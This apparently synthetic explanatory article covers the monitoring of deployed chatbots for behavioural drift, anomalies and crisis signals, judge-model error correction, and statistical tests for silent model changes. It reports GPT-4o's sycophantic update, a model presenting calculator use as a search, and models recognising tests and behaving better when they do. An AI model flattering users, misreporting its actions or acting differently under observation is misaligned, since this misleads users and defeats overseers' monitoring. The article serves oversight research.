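# Monitoring Deployed Chatbots for Drift, Anomalies and Crisis Signals, with an Auditable Reason for Each Alert

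## What monitoring a deployed chatbot involves

A chatbot answers people's messages with text from a large language model, a statistical model trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next. Monitoring begins when people start using the chatbot for real purposes. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement after that point as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. They argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring, because they take place under controlled conditions, unlike real use, and because a chatbot may give different answers to the same message. The chatbot may also change after the tests, and such changes create much of the work of monitoring.

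Suppose a company, the operator, runs a general-purpose chatbot with 1 million weekly users. The operator did not train the model. It pays another company, the provider, and sends each message to the provider's servers through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. In a normal week, the chatbot refuses 4% of requests. If each user makes ten requests a week, that is 400,000 refusals out of 10 million requests. One Monday, the refusal rate is 5%. The chatbot may have changed, its users may have changed, or the rate may always be higher on Mondays.

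### The parts that can change

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. A provider changes them when it trains the model further or rounds them to lower precision to save money (quantization). The model name that a customer's software calls can stay the same when the weights change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese provider that has used the name deepseek-chat for several successive model versions since May 2024.

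A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A single line in it can affect the model's performance. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. While investigating complaints, the company ran a wider set of tests, found a 3% drop in performance on one of them, and removed the line on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

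Sampling settings control how software picks the next token, a word or part of a word, using the probabilities the model has computed. One setting, temperature, determines how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. In August 2025, new sampling code at Anthropic exposed an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and on some requests the most likely token was excluded. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the fault as intermittent, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

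Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium on 4 March 2026 to cut delays, and restored it on 7 April after users complained. The setting can affect safety as well as quality. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew, but with reasoning on, they looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice. This held even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan induced this change deliberately, but an operator who shortens reasoning to save money could expose behaviour that earlier tests did not show.

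Filters are separate programs that block or replace a message or a reply. A stricter filter raises the refusal rate even if the model would have answered. Tools such as web search feed outside material into the answer, so a new search index can change the chatbot's answer to the same question. Memory is whatever the software passes back to the model from earlier turns or conversations. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and users found the assistant forgetful and repetitive.

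Faults can also come from the serving software, which spreads requests over many machines. In August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A separate fault put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

The operator in the example writes its own system prompt, picks its own tools and filters, and can log every change to them. It controls neither the weights nor the serving software, and the provider may run its own filters. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that new weights, a new safety policy, a new serving system and ordinary randomness can all look alike from outside. In the paper's small trial, which ran 25 prompts three to five times each on several Claude models, a database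 function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper treats this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change, but with so few runs, chance explains it just as well.

Providers also struggle to detect faults. Although Anthropic could inspect its own weights and code, in both 2025 and 2026 it could not at first distinguish complaints from ordinary user feedback, and its routine evaluations missed the faults.

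### Drift, anomalies, crisis signals and alerts

To recognise a change, the operator needs a baseline, which is a record of the chatbot's normal behaviour, including how much it varies from day to day. *Behavioural drift* is a lasting change from the baseline in how the chatbot responds to comparable inputs. The example chatbot has drifted if it explained how to dispose of old batteries until June and has declined to do so ever since.

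A steady refusal rate does not rule drift out. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, offers a simple statistic for comparing two versions of a system:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives for request $x$, such as an answer or a refusal, so $D$ is the share of requests on which the two versions differ. Suppose the operator sends the same 1,000 requests to the old and new versions, and each refuses 40. If the new version answers 15 requests that the old one refused and refuses 15 that the old one answered, both have a refusal rate of 4%, but $D$ is 3%. The changes may be improvements, but the operator now knows which 30 requests to read. $D$ does not detect changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same.

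*Input shift* is a change in who the users are or what they ask. It can change a measured rate even when the chatbot responds as before. Suppose the example chatbot refuses 22% of questions about medicines and 2% of everything else. When medicines make up 10% of requests, the overall rate is 0.10 × 22% + 0.90 × 2% = 4%. If a news story raises that share to 15%, the rate rises to 5% with no change to the chatbot, which could explain the Monday reading.

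*Within-conversation drift* is a change in a chatbot's behaviour between the early and late turns of one conversation. A chatbot has drifted in this sense if it declines at turn 3 to help a user stop taking a prescribed drug, then supplies a plan for doing so at turn 60. The same chatbot may show no behavioural drift if it has done this in long conversations since its release.

An *anomaly* is an event, or a group of events, that is improbable under the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. For example, three hundred users might paste the same odd paragraph within an hour; they may be attackers sharing a trick, or a school class with an assignment. A *crisis signal* is evidence in a conversation that someone may soon come to serious harm, or that the chatbot's reply is making such harm more likely. An example is a message from a user who writes that she has said her goodbyes and will not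 be here tomorrow. A chatbot with a million weekly users may receive such messages every day, so a crisis signal is not necessarily an anomaly, and a monitor that checks only for unusual events could miss it.

An *alert* is a recorded notice that a monitoring rule or model has fired and that someone must decide what to do. A rule that fires when the daily refusal rate passes 4.5% would create one on the Monday in question. A *named reason* is an entry from a published, versioned list that gives the ground for the alert and links to the evidence. Here it could be "refusal rate above baseline", with the day's counts attached. The rule is the trigger and the counts are the evidence. The cause is whatever produced those counts, perhaps a new filter at the provider, and the operator does not know it yet on Monday morning.

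### Message, conversation, user, population

The operator can take measurements at four levels: the message, the conversation, the user and the population. A problem that is obvious at one level may be invisible at another. A Thai word in an English answer shows up in a single message, but drift within a conversation shows up only when someone compares its turns. The operator can see that a person has grown more desperate over six weeks of short chats only by linking those chats, which somewhat reduces privacy. The rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 5% shows up at the population level. It means 100,000 extra refusals a week, each of which may look normal on its own.

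The share of users affected by a problem can differ greatly from the share of requests affected. If 4% of requests were refused at random, a user with ten requests a week would get at least one refusal with probability $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about 34%. Real refusals cluster on certain topics and people, so the true share of users would probably be lower, and some users would be refused repeatedly. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 showed a similar difference. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of the Claude Code users active during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than average.

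### How mature the practice is

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 people. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, and excerpts from 87 papers, by theme. Rao and colleagues arrived at six categories of monitoring.

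| Category | What it measures | A question of that kind about the example chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does it still answer the requests it answered in spring? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How many requests time out? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Does it agree with users' mistakes more often in long conversations? |
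| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Has a trick for getting past the filters spread? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the operator meet its monitoring duties under the EU AI Act? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's lives | Do daily users become more isolated? |

Most drift falls under functionality. Crisis signals have no category of their own and sit somewhere between human factors and large-scale impacts.

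The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all still "nascent". Participants asked how to set a baseline and how far a system may stray from it before someone steps in. They had trouble detecting drift and lacked trustworthy labelled data to check against. One participant did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. These findings come from notes, not recordings, of what practitioners said, and Rao and colleagues did not test any method.

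A more recent review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), covers 94 academic and industry sources and shows a similar pattern. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use. The evidence for generative AI, which includes chatbots, comes mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims.

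### The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made what is still the best-known measurement of a chatbot changing over time. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, on eight tasks that included arithmetic, sensitive questions, programming and a medical exam. They sent the same questions to both versions of each model, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low.

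The most widely reported result concerned prime numbers. Chen and colleagues tested the models on 500 primes and 500 composites (numbers with smaller factors) and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which scores about 50% without any arithmetic because half the numbers were composite.

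The first version of the paper tested only primes, and the drop in accuracy looked much larger, from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this measured a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. They tested the same models on 500 composites and found that March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and June GPT-4 nearly always guessed "composite", so the original result reflected a change in the default guess. They say a model gets its capabilities from its long initial training, which companies do not repeat, and that cheaper fine-tuning can then bring out or suppress those capabilities.

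The revised figures complicate this a little, because a model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on the mixed test, and March GPT-4 scored 84%. The choice of composites probably accounts for much of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, and roughly 95% of composites in the range have one, so their set was much harder than Chen and colleagues' random sample. Apparently, March GPT-4 could recognize composites with small factors but guessed at the others.

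The dispute matters less to an operator than it seems to, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge, because a product that relies on a certain form of answer breaks when the form changes, even if the model could still do the task with another prompt. Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so their study is not evidence of a secret change, although Chishti and colleagues cite it for drift "without any version change". Chen and colleagues also asked the same version the same questions again to measure how much its answers varied by chance, and Kaplan cites their rates of disagreement as 2.8% and 7.0%. Later studies, such as Kaplan's, added deliberate changes of known strength and reported the smallest shift that the method can detect.

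### The order of the work

After Monday's 5% reading, the operator first counts refusals in real conversations and sends a fixed set of requests to see whether the chatbot treats them as it did before. The operator then decides whether 5% lies outside the baseline's normal variation. If it does, an alert goes out with a named reason and the counts behind it. Next, someone checks the reason. If the alert names a new filter as the reason, the operator can run the same requests with the old filter in place, and if the rate stays at 5%, the named reason was wrong. A person then changes the filter, writes to the provider or closes the alert. For a crisis signal, the response to the user has to come before any long inquiry into the reason. Finally, someone who did not build the system audits a sample of past alerts, and a sample of conversations that raised none, to see whether the records support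 the operator's conclusions.

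## Choosing what to measure and fixing a baseline

Refusals are fairly easy to recognise and count, but many worries about a chatbot are vaguer. Suppose the operator in the example hears that the chatbot flatters users. To find out whether flattery has increased, someone has to decide which replies count as flattery and where to look for them, then measure how much the resulting figure varies when nothing has changed.

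### From a worry to answer categories

The operator can begin with a situation in which a flattering reply and an honest one clearly differ. For example, a user asks for an opinion on her plan to put her savings into a café whose rent is higher than its expected sales. The reply may point out the problem, mention it but play it down, or praise the plan without mentioning the problem. Two people can independently sort replies into these three categories and check how often they agree.

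The operator also has to decide beforehand how to count the middle category. Suppose the shares are 80%, 15% and 5% in June, and 70%, 25% and 5% in July. The chatbot has become worse by ten percentage points if only a clear warning counts as a good answer, but it hasn't changed if any mention of the problem counts. Kaplan takes the strict view. In one of his tests, which checks whether a model turns down resources or access that its task does not need, a hedged reply counts against the model. He also keeps a question only if no reasonable reviewer would dispute which answer is right.

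Each behaviour needs its own score. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared a model trained on harmful advice with the original on seven traits. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions alongside flattery. A measure that counted only compliments would have missed much of this behaviour.

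OpenAI's offline tests of the update, which ran the model on stored prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update's training had included a new reward based on the same kind of ratings, so a version that won approval by agreeing with people was likely to do well in the trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

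OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers. OpenAI gave no figures for the tests or the trial, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

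OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days after the release. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had a measure of sycophancy by August. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. In a random sample of replies to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two methods gave fairly similar results, but OpenAI had also trained the model to lower a sycophancy score, and it called the live figures preliminary.

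### Fixed probes and live conversations

A probe has the same wording every time, so changes in what users ask cannot explain a change in the answers. The operator can also write probes about dangerous requests that users seldom make. But probes cover only what their author thought of, and the failure rate on deliberately difficult probes is not the rate users experience. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that a model may recognise handwritten prompts as tests.

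A sample of live conversations shows how often something happens to users, and it includes long exchanges and topics that nobody wrote a probe for. Its weaknesses are input shift, the loss of privacy when someone reads the conversations, and a poor chance of catching rare events. If a behaviour occurs once in 200,000 messages, the example chatbot would produce it about 50 times a week, but a random sample of 6,700 messages would have only a 3% chance of including it.

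A third method combines the two. The operator takes stored conversations, removes the chatbot's last reply and has another version of the model write a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how OpenAI's models would behave after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and scored both the new replies and the real ones after release with the same judge prompts. For 13 kinds of bad behaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 cases, compared with seven using OpenAI's set of difficult prompts.

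The method was less successful at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. In the worst case, it predicted that a model would use its browser as a calculator and present this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test and live environments, especially in tools. An operator who replays old conversations should therefore keep the tools as close to the live ones as possible. Replayed conversations also reflect the topics of the period when the operator stored them.

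Replay seems to make tests harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 took 5.4% of real conversations for tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and almost 100% of traditional test items. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of some behavioural tests. A probe set could therefore show steady behaviour while live behaviour changed.

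### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan checked probes the way a laboratory checks a scale, by measuring the same thing twice and then measuring things whose values are already known. He tested two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

He began with stems, his term for questions that each ask about one disposition, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model rewrote each stem in six ways, and each version served as a probe. The sets on self-interest and on accepting oversight each had 30 stems and 180 probes. A third set had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. A separate language model, the judge, sorted the replies into the answer categories.

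The next step was a null test, in which every version of a model answered every probe twice. The true difference between the two samples was zero, so any measured difference was noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the two self-interest readings typically differed by about three points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, excluded zero in two cases, about as many as expected by chance. The null test does not cover some sources of noise, such as variation between servers, which also changed readings of the same unmodified model by up to about three points.

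To produce changes of known strength, Kaplan then trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared each copy with one trained only on correct answers, because any further training can change a model. For example, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on correct answers alone. The table shows the change in the share of good answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

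| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The gap between the two Qwen rows shows how much drift reasoning hid, about 29 points at a harmful share of 75%. In a further experiment at the same share, only 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another possibility is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the original safety training. He did not establish which explanation is right, but in either case an operator should record the reasoning setting with every result and, where the provider allows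 it, also run the probes with reasoning off.

He also found that the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and the models' own randomness for most of the rest. So asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would.

When Kaplan found no change, he reported how large a change could still be present. For the 75% copy with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the change ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so a drift of more than about three points is unlikely in that setting. For the 25% copy with reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, so a drop of nine points is still possible.

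Two judge models rated Kaplan's probes 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. Answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others, which is mildly reassuring. Kaplan did not study models that hide their behaviour on purpose, so this result is not evidence about them.

The study has other limits. Both models are small, and most doses rest on a single training run. Kaplan produced all the drift himself, so the results don't show how well the method would detect a provider's ordinary update. To check the judge, Kaplan labelled only 20 replies, and an AI assistant labelled those and 40 more.

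### How many conversations are enough

Suppose the operator wants to tell a refusal rate of 4% from one of 5%. The usual aim is to detect a real difference 80% of the time (the power of the test) while reporting a difference that does not exist only 5% of the time (its level). For two samples of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

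Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 4% and 5%, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.0475 = 0.0859. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.0001 gives about 6,700 conversations in each sample. Telling 4% from 4.5% takes about 25,500, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably reveal only changes of 11 to 23 points.

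The formula assumes that the conversations are independent, but paraphrases are not, because a model that handles one version of a question badly will probably handle the others badly too. If the answers to $m$ paraphrases have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the result is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for unrelated questions. With six paraphrases and a correlation of 0.4, this factor is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, about the highest in Kaplan's data. 180 answers then carry as much information as 60 independent ones, and the requirement of 6,700 rises to about 20,000. Kaplan accounted for this by using the stem as the unit when calculating his intervals.

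Live conversations have the same problem when one person asks about the same medicine fifty times. The operator can treat the user as the unit in the calculation. Taking only one conversation per user also works, but it gives occasional users more weight and so measures something slightly different.

The example chatbot handles about 1.4 million requests a day. A filter can log its own blocks, but recognising a refusal that the model writes in its own words takes a judge model, and judging every reply costs money. Suppose the operator judges 1,000 random replies a day instead. If the true refusal rate is 4%, chance alone could put the daily figure anywhere between about 2.8% and 5.2%, so Monday's 5% would mean little. If the 5% came from all 1.4 million requests, chance could not explain it, but the rate might still rise every Monday.

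The baseline has to cover several weeks as well as enough conversations. It should also stay fixed. If the operator compares each week only with the week before, a rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points a week will go from 4% to 5% in ten weeks, though no weekly comparison shows a large change. Along with the baseline figures, the operator should store the model name, system prompt, sampling and reasoning settings, tools, filters, the judge model and its instructions, and the replies.

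### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge model makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its false positive rate is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as refusals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard relationship, which in words is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

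Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the false positive rate is 2% and the true refusal rate is 4%. The judge will report 0.90 × 4% + 0.02 × 96%, or about 5.5%. To recover the true rate, the operator subtracts the false positive rate and divides by the difference between the two error figures:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

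This gives (5.52% − 2%) / 0.88 = 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, using error rates estimated from a sample of replies that people have labelled (a calibration set).

The accuracy of the correction depends on that sample. If people labelled 500 replies that were not refusals and the judge flagged ten of them as refusals, the false positive rate is 2%, give or take 1.2 points. That uncertainty alone moves the corrected refusal rate by about 1.3 points either way, more than the change the operator is looking for. A weak judge makes the corrected rate even less certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 20%, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the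 corrected rate.

The labelled sample also has to resemble live conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction goes wrong when the judge's error rates on live content differ from those on the labelled sample. If the judge catches 90% of the plain refusals in the sample but only 70% of the politer ones in live use, the operator will calculate a rate of 3.1% when the true rate is 4%.

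A judge with low sensitivity can also make a bad system look free of defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in live use that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. A result of zero from such a judge is weak evidence that there are few defects.

An operator who only wants to know whether the rate has changed can avoid some of these difficulties. If the same judge scores both periods with the same error rates, the false positives largely cancel, and the observed change in the example is 0.88 times the true change. Kaplan makes this argument for using a judge less capable than the model it scores. The argument fails if the change occurs only in cases the judge cannot detect. It also fails if a new version of the chatbot words its refusals in a way the judge detects less often, because the judge's sensitivity then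 falls even though the judge is the same.

### When the judge itself changes

The judge is often a commercial model behind an API, so it can change without notice too. Suppose its false positive rate rises from 2% to 3% while the chatbot keeps refusing 4% of requests. The observed refusal rate rises from 5.5% to 6.5%. If the judge had stayed the same and the chatbot had begun refusing 5% of requests, the observed rate would have risen to 6.4%. The operator could not tell from the daily figures whether the judge or the chatbot had changed.

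The operator can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot by having today's judge re-score stored replies from the baseline period. The text is the same, so if replies that scored 5.5% in spring now score 6.5%, the judge has changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a continuous version of this idea using answers that people had already rated, called anchors. Replacing one Gemini judge with another raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the original judge to be stricter lowered the average helpfulness score for the same answers by 0.15. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five live items, the method detected the replacement in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every twenty live items, it detected the replacement in four of 60 runs on each.

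The stricter instructions were a harder test because they made the chatbot appear to get worse. On chatbot answers, the method attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the chatbot in the other ten. In half of those 120 runs the chatbot had also got worse, but Li's rule reports only a change in the judge when both alarms go off close together. After finding a change in the judge, the operator therefore still has to check the chatbot, preferably by scoring old and new replies with the same version of the judge.

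Changing the judge model can raise or lower the average score, or cause most items to receive the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient. The new Gemma model was stricter on a specially built test set, but not clearly so on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different, specific justification for each.

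These faults need different remedies. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the operator can adjust for it. If the new judge ranks the replies differently, no adjustment will restore the old ranking, so the operator has to rescore the baseline replies with the new judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is useless for that task. Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 judge calls on fixed examples before switching. Their evidence comes from research proposals, and the Mistral fault did not appear when the same model judged code, so an operator should run the audit on the chatbot's own replies.

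## Testing whether the model behind an interface has changed

An operator who only wants to know whether the provider has changed something can compare the model's raw output at two times. This doesn't require a judge to score behaviour, so it avoids the judge's errors. The operator sends the test requests to an endpoint, meaning one model at one provider's address, and leaves out the chatbot's own system prompt, filters and tools, because otherwise any edit to the system prompt could set off the test.

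### The two hypotheses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two samples. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the endpoint answers prompt $x$ with text $y$ in June, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the same probability in July. The hypotheses are

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \text{ for every test prompt and answer}$$

$$H_1: P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x) \text{ for at least one}$$

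The operator sees only samples of answers drawn from $P$ and $Q$. A test reduces the samples to one number, the statistic, which tends to be larger when June and July differ more. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The operator concludes that something has changed when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, such as 5%. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the operator can also draw the first sample from a private copy to test whether the endpoint matches the published model.

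*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an endpoint's behaviour can change while the provider considers the model the same throughout. A change in behaviour over time therefore does not necessarily mean that the model was swapped.

### Why identical requests give different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

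$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws a token at random with these probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets nearly all the probability, so the same request should always produce the same answer.

An unchanged model often answers identical requests differently, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token, because the scores vary slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a post by the company Thinking Machines, gives the example that $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ equals 0 on a computer, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ equals 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The original post, which Willison (2025) quotes, identifies the varying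 load on the server as the main reason identical requests get different answers. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of chip. A single different answer therefore doesn't show that the model has changed, so a test has to compare distributions of answers.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues' test compares whole answers to the same prompt. It needs a measure of how similar two answers are, called a kernel, and the one that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

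$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the term in the sum is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. If each word is one token, "The shop opens late" and "The shop closes late" score 3. This is the Hamming kernel. The statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages:

$$\text{MMD} = \overline{k}_{\text{June, June}} + \overline{k}_{\text{July, July}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{June, July}}$$

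Suppose two June answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two July answers, but a June answer and a July answer agree at only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, before any rescaling. If nothing had changed, the June-to-July average would also be about 12 and the MMD about 0.

In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that were quantized or that watermarked their text with a hidden statistical pattern. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. More than half the time, it also detected that a model had been trained further on a thousand examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

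Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got worse results with 8-bit versions of smaller models, where statistical power stayed below 20%. They also trained classifiers to distinguish quantized models' text from the originals', but these were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Asking the model for its name can't replace testing, because a system prompt can instruct it to give a different one.

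### Log-probability tracking

Text reveals only which token the software drew. Some APIs also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A probability of 61%, for example, has a log-probability of about −0.5. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter, "x", and request one token of output with its log-probabilities. They do this $N$ times in each period and average the log-probability of each token. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value on that list. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

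$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{\text{June}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{July}} \right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens and $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$. The p-value comes from a permutation test. For example, suppose the operator sends three requests each month, and the reply can begin with "Hello" or "Hi".

| Request | "Hello" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
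| June 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| June 2 | −0.52 | −1.16 |
| June 3 | −0.48 | −1.18 |
| July 1 | −0.60 | −1.04 |
| July 2 | −0.62 | −1.00 |
| July 3 | −0.58 | −1.02 |

The June averages are −0.50 and −1.18, and the July averages are −0.60 and −1.02. The absolute differences are 0.10 and 0.16, so $S$ = 0.13.

If nothing changed between the months, every division of the six replies into two groups of three was equally likely. Swapping June 3 with July 1, for instance, gives differences of 0.02 and 0.067, so $S$ is about 0.04. There are 20 ways to choose which three replies are labeled June. Only the real division and the same division with the months exchanged give an $S$ of 0.13 or more, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%.

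That isn't below 5%, even though the two months don't overlap, because three requests per month are too few for this test to reach 5%. With four per month, there are 70 ways to divide the requests between the months, and a clean separation would give 2/70, or 2.9%. Chauvin and colleagues use ten per month, which allows 184,756 divisions, so in practice software tries a random selection of them.

Many APIs do not return log-probabilities. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service among those that did not. Later that year, Chauvin and colleagues got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

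### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

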